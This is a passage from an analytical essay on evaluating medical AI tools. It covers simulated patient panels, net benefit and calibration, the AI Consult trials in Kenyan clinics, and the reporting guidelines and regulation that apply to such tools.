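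Lammons and colleagues, who are three involvement professionals and a member of the public, call it a category error to treat this output as lived experience. A language model produces text from patterns in its training data, which may underrepresent or distort the groups the panel is meant to include. They argue that researchers also lose the chance to learn from disagreement with real people, and that institutions will be tempted to stop at the first pass to save money. In their view, people are missing from panels because of problems with trust, money, time and power, which an invented persona does nothing to fix. They acknowledge that their own jobs are among those an invented coordinator might replace, but this interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

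The coordinators' ratings are limited evidence, because a professional can judge whether a comment sounds relevant but can't notice that a comment is missing if nobody in the room has thought of it. A model trained on text from before 2020 could have simulated a convincing patient who recovered from a virus in two weeks, but it could not have described long COVID, because nobody had written about it yet.

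Adding more personas wouldn't help much either, because they share the model's mistakes. If the errors of n panel members correlate with each other at ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people when we want an average opinion. With a made-up correlation of 0.2, a hundred personas are worth about five people.

A defender of simulated panels could fairly reply that 14 real patients also miss a great deal, and that a model trained on thousands of patients' posts might well raise a problem none of the 14 has had. But it would be better to have the model search the posts and show where each point came from, so that someone can check that a patient really said it. Even this needs care. Picker, a charity that surveys patients, compared four AI systems' accounts of patients' experiences with the results of a 2024 NHS inpatient survey. The systems generally got the headline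 findings right, but they were more likely to reframe qualitative findings and inequalities, which simulated panels are supposed to supply.

The dispute is partly about which tasks suit simulated readers. Researchers could reasonably use them to check whether a leaflet is too long or uses unfamiliar words, which would save real patients a tedious job. Lammons and colleagues would probably still object, since they tell researchers in their checklist to ask at least one real person whenever someone could answer from lived experience. But they welcome AI for translation, captions and other help that lets more people take part, which would partly address the unrepresentativeness that Steele and colleagues complain about.

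The two sides could test how well real and simulated patient panels help decide what a tool should do. Researchers would give both panels the same design problem, mix up their suggestions, and ask developers which ones would change the tool, without telling them where each came from. The problem would have to be new. An account of the heart-failure workshop is now online, so a model that proposed a patient-facing tool with no frightening numbers might only be repeating what 11 patients had already said.

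## How to test a tool against patients' accounts

Even a tool that patients helped to design can give wrong answers. To find its errors, researchers compare its answers with ones they treat as correct. They usually use diagnosis codes or clinicians' ratings, because the codes are already in the record and a panel of doctors can rate almost anything.

Tests against those yardsticks can't detect mistakes that the tool has learned from clinicians. In the earlier made-up example, doctors scanned 90 of the 100 patients whose pain they believed and 30 of the 100 they doubted, and a model trained on their records passed its test on new patients. Giving the model the patients' own accounts would not have exposed the problem, because both groups had the same pain and the word "claims" did predict what doctors would record. If researchers had scanned the 80 people the doctors left out, they would have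 found 2 more cases among the believed patients and 14 among the doubted ones, and the model's estimates for the doubted patients would have looked far too low. Scanning a random sample of the 80 would be cheaper and would probably reveal the same problem.

### Choosing the yardstick

The best standard for judging a tool depends on what the tool is for. A diagnostic tool needs to be checked against a test or a long follow-up that researchers apply to everyone in the same way, whatever the doctors suspected. For a tool that estimates pain, the best standard is the patient's own rating, which is why the knee X-ray researchers used it as their label. Only the patient can judge whether a recommendation fits what she wants.

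The same advice can score well on one measure and badly on another. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of encounters included an actively harmful recommendation. If both figures cover the same encounters, some of the advice must have followed the guidelines and still been harmful.

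Some researchers have used patients' reports as their main measure. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a Gemini-based agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment with a control agent. The main outcome combined how prepared, capable and satisfied people felt with how likely they were to use the agent again. Feeling prepared matters to patients, but it doesn't show that their doctors reached better diagnoses, and likelihood of reuse is better evidence about the product than about anyone's health.

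### AI Consult on two yardsticks

The 2025 study of AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi, used both physicians' ratings and patients' reports. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to have the tool. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visits to ask whether they felt better, a structured question with five possible answers.

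| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error, according to physicians | about 35% | about 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error, according to physicians | about 57% | about 49% |
| Patients who said they were not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patients who went to another clinic or hospital without a referral | 2.9% | 3.0% |

(The error rates in the table follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report, which were 16% for diagnosis and 13% for treatment.)

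The physicians found a treatment error in about half the visits, but about 96% of the patients who answered felt better eight days later. AI Consult prevented treatment errors in about 7 visits out of 100, while the share of patients who still felt unwell fell by half a percentage point, a drop that chance could easily explain.

Korom and colleagues suggest that the question to patients may not have been sensitive enough, that the follow-up and the study were short, and that too few patients answered. About 60% had no outcome data. The study was also too small to reliably detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. By a rough calculation, that would take about 24,000 answers in each group, and the researchers had between 7,000 and 8,000.

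A larger study might still find little difference, because most people who go to a clinic with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician does. Some errors, such as missing high blood pressure, also do harm that nobody feels within eight days. Physicians' ratings are a better measure of these errors.

The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. AI Consult pointed out gaps in the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians who had it were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in errors in taking the patient's history, but a rater can't tell from a note whether the clinician failed to ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes and not in the care. Two raters judging the same visit also agreed little on whether it contained an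 error. Their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29.

The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and the models' ratings showed larger improvements in history and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason. This is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. A language model had coached the clinicians on their notes, so another language model might well rate those notes highly.

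Patients' reports were misleading in a different way. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if physicians thought they had received inappropriate medication (7.9%) than if all their medication was appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues take this to mean that patients' behaviour partly reflects whether they felt they got the medicine they needed. A patient given a needless antibiotic for a cold may go home satisfied, so developers who judged a tool only by patients' satisfaction would reward overprescribing.

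A later trial in Penda's clinics combined patients' reports with physicians' judgments. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group the patients were in, then decided which of the reported events counted as treatment failures, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis.

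The physicians again preferred the notes from the AI group, which had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in failures, which is the fall in the odds after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. Chance could explain the adjusted difference too.

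Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care. Few developers could afford that. They could detect a difference with fewer patients by recruiting sicker ones, or by using a graded score for what patients can do, as the cancer symptom trials did.

### Building the tool twice

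To find out whether patients' accounts improve a particular tool, researchers can build it with and without them. Both versions use the same patients' records, and one adds each patient's account. Staff must collect the accounts before anyone knows the outcome, because people who have had a bad result may remember warning signs they would not have mentioned at the time. Researchers then test both versions on new patients, preferably at other clinics, and compare the two on discrimination, calibration and net benefit.

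Discrimination, measured by the c statistic, is how well a tool ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the condition. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancer. When researchers tested it on 894 women, its c statistic was an excellent 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the c statistic unchanged, but doctors would then reassure women who almost certainly had cancer.

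Neither measure shows whether using the tool leads to better decisions. Net benefit does this by counting the true cases a tool finds and subtracting a penalty for its false alarms:

net benefit = (true cases found − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the threshold, the predicted risk at which doctors act. A doctor who acts at 10% accepts nine false alarms for each true case, and so treats the harm of one false alarm as one ninth of the benefit of finding a true case. The formula gives the same ratio, since 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

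Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test both versions of a tool on 1,000 new patients at a 10% threshold:

| Per 1,000 patients | Records alone | Records plus account |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 30 | 36 |
| False alarms | 150 | 160 |
| Penalty for false alarms (one ninth each) | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Net benefit | 13.3 | 18.2 |

Adding the account improves the net benefit by about 5 cases per 1,000 patients, because the tool finds six more cases and its ten extra false alarms cancel out about one of them. Staff therefore have to collect about 200 accounts to gain one net case. That takes little time if each account takes a minute, but a lot if each requires an hour-long interview.

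With only 1,000 patients, the difference could also be due to chance. If the fuller version caught eight cases that the other missed and missed two that the other caught, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. A reliable test would need several thousand patients.

The result also depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and doctors don't agree on this. For the ovarian model, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Patients should have a say too. If they thought a false alarm did a third as much harm as finding a true case did good, the records-only tool in the example would score 30 − 50, or −20, which is worse than flagging nobody. That penalty might well be right for an opioid score, because a patient can lose her doctor over a false alarm. Researchers can avoid settling on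 one figure by drawing a decision curve. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that this curve shows net benefit at a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

A third version of the tool would test whether patients' stories add anything to structured answers, which earlier studies of self-report did not test. The first version would get only the records, the second the records and a few yes/no answers, and the third the records and the patient's account in her own words. If the second and third did equally well on new patients, the developers could drop the account from that tool's inputs, though doctors might still have other reasons to listen to it.

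### Cases where the tool and the patient disagree

Net benefit is an average over all patients, so a tool can score well and still be badly wrong about the ones who object to its output. A disagreement test would examine those patients separately. Before seeing the tool's estimate, staff would record what each patient says. Researchers would collect every case in which the two conflict, such as a patient who says something is badly wrong when the tool puts her risk at 3%. They shouldn't rely on complaints, because patients who objected and turned out to be wrong rarely complain. Assessors who know neither the tool's estimate nor the patient's view would then determine each patient's condition.

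Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 patients object to a tool's estimate that they have a 3% chance of being seriously ill. Half speak the doctor's language and half need an interpreter. Among those who speak the doctor's language, 4 turn out to be seriously ill, so the tool was about right and their objections added little. Among those who need an interpreter, 18 are seriously ill, six times as many as the tool predicted.

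Of the 100 objecting patients who needed an interpreter, 18 were right. A doctor who investigates any risk of 10% or more should have investigated all 100, even though most of the objecting patients in both groups were wrong. Researchers should compare the share of objecting patients who were right with the risk at which doctors investigate, not just ask whether the patient or the tool was right more often.

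This would provide part of the evidence that Hummel wants before anyone calls disbelief unjust. The counts show how much credibility patients' objections deserved, at least on this question. If the researchers also record what the doctors did, they can see how much credibility the patients got. If doctors sent home 90 of the 100 patients in each group, they gave equal weight to objections that deserved very different weight. Finding out why would take something like the experiment suggested earlier, with the same account and different scores. Developers could correct the tool without that answer, for example by adding the patient's objection as an input.

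The test could also support the tool. If, in every group, objections proved right no more often than the tool predicted, its critics would have to accept that doctors can reasonably follow it on that question.

About 100 conflicts per group are enough to tell a 10% rate of being right from a 25% rate. If one patient in 20 disagrees with the tool, researchers would need to recruit about 2,000 patients from each group, and several hospitals would have to pool their cases to study small minorities. Researchers would also have to investigate each conflict straight away, since it would be wrong to wait and see which patients got worse.

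Some disagreements between a tool and a patient can't be settled with independent evidence. No scan can show whether a fibromyalgia patient is in as much pain as she says, and nobody can prove that Kathryn will never misuse opioids. Researchers could still check the explanation Kathryn gave. They should report the cases they can't resolve as unresolved, because counting them in the tool's favour would assume that the tool is right.

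Some of this work can happen before a tool reaches patients. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* suggests using simulations to study how clinicians communicate conflicting results. Later trials would compare the AI tool with usual care and with a well-designed decision aid that uses no AI. The second comparison matters because asking patients better questions might improve care without any software.

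Before seeing the results, people who disagree about a tool could write down what would change their minds. Someone who prefers measured data might agree to include patients' accounts if they raised net benefit by at least 2 cases per 1,000, judged against an independent standard. Someone who values stories might agree to leave them out if yes/no answers worked as well and patients' objections proved right no more often than the tool predicted. The result would apply only to that tool, since accounts might add a great deal to a tool for breathlessness but nothing to one that reads retinal scans.

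### What guidelines and regulators ask for

No reporting guideline or regulator discussed here requires either of these tests. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. They have no legal force, although a journal can require authors to follow them.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current checklist for studies that build or test prediction models, replacing a 2015 version. Under item 19 of 27, researchers report any involvement of patients and the public "or state no involvement", so those who involved nobody can comply in one sentence. Of the experts surveyed, 69% wanted the item, just under the 70% needed, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it made the final list.

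Other items in TRIPOD+AI may do more to protect patients. Researchers should explain why they chose the outcome, say whether they assessed it in the same way across social groups, and report how well the model performs in important subgroups. If the doubted patients came mostly from one social group, an honest report on how the outcome was assessed for the model of doubted pain would have had to disclose that the scans were unevenly distributed. But Collins and colleagues make clear that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model.

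Martens, Bakunda and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, propose involving patients in meeting other items too, including the choice of outcome. They cite a project in which a patient partner pointed out that whether people take their prescribed medicines could affect a model's accuracy, which the researchers had not considered. But many researchers leave even item 19 blank. Eight of the nine studies reviewed in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* did not mention patient involvement.

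The DECIDE-AI checklist, published in 2022, covers the first small trials of a decision-support tool with real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. One general item covers how patients took part in framing the research question and designing and running the study.

FUTURE-AI, which the heart-failure workshop used, is also voluntary, but it goes further by covering how developers should build and monitor a tool. *ESR Essentials* lists its six principles as fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The final version, published in the *BMJ* in 2025, recommends involving stakeholders, including patients, throughout a tool's life.

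The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Its 2022 guidance recommends that manufacturers who use patient-reported outcomes choose measures that matter to patients and that patients can understand. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers need not use patient-reported outcomes at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, but the exemption covers only software for health professionals. A company that rebuilt its tool for patients, as the 11 heart-failure patients wanted, might therefore face more regulation.

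The European Union's Medical Device Regulation legally requires a manufacturer to show a clinical benefit, which it defines in terms of "patient-relevant" outcomes. An outcome such as survival can be relevant to patients without anyone having asked them about it. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical tools, but it leaves stakeholder participation in design to voluntary codes. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar wrote in March 2026 that the Act's obligations were due to phase in through 2027, although the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone those for high-risk systems.

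Ankolekar argues that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven recommendations. That right may be limited, because the relevant article applies to a list of uses that includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. EU data protection law offers safeguards against fully automated decisions, but Ankolekar points out that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. Ankolekar would judge explanations by whether patients can say, after the appointment, what the tool recommended, how certain the recommendation was, what the tool's limitations are and what the alternatives were. A hospital could test this with a short questionnaire.

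Some tools are not regulated as medical devices. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult fell outside its scope, so ethics committees and the trial's own monitors did the safety checks.

Approval may also miss the harm that critics of NarxCare describe. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, write that regulators usually assess medical AI for safety, clinical performance and efficacy, and that harms such as being disbelieved may fall outside existing rules. Their 20 UK participants, 17 of whom identified with a minority or marginalised group, thought regulators had the main responsibility for preventing such harms. A sample this small can't represent the public, but a disagreement test would give regulators something to measure. Hospitals could also ask for the results before buying a tool, without waiting for the law to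 change.
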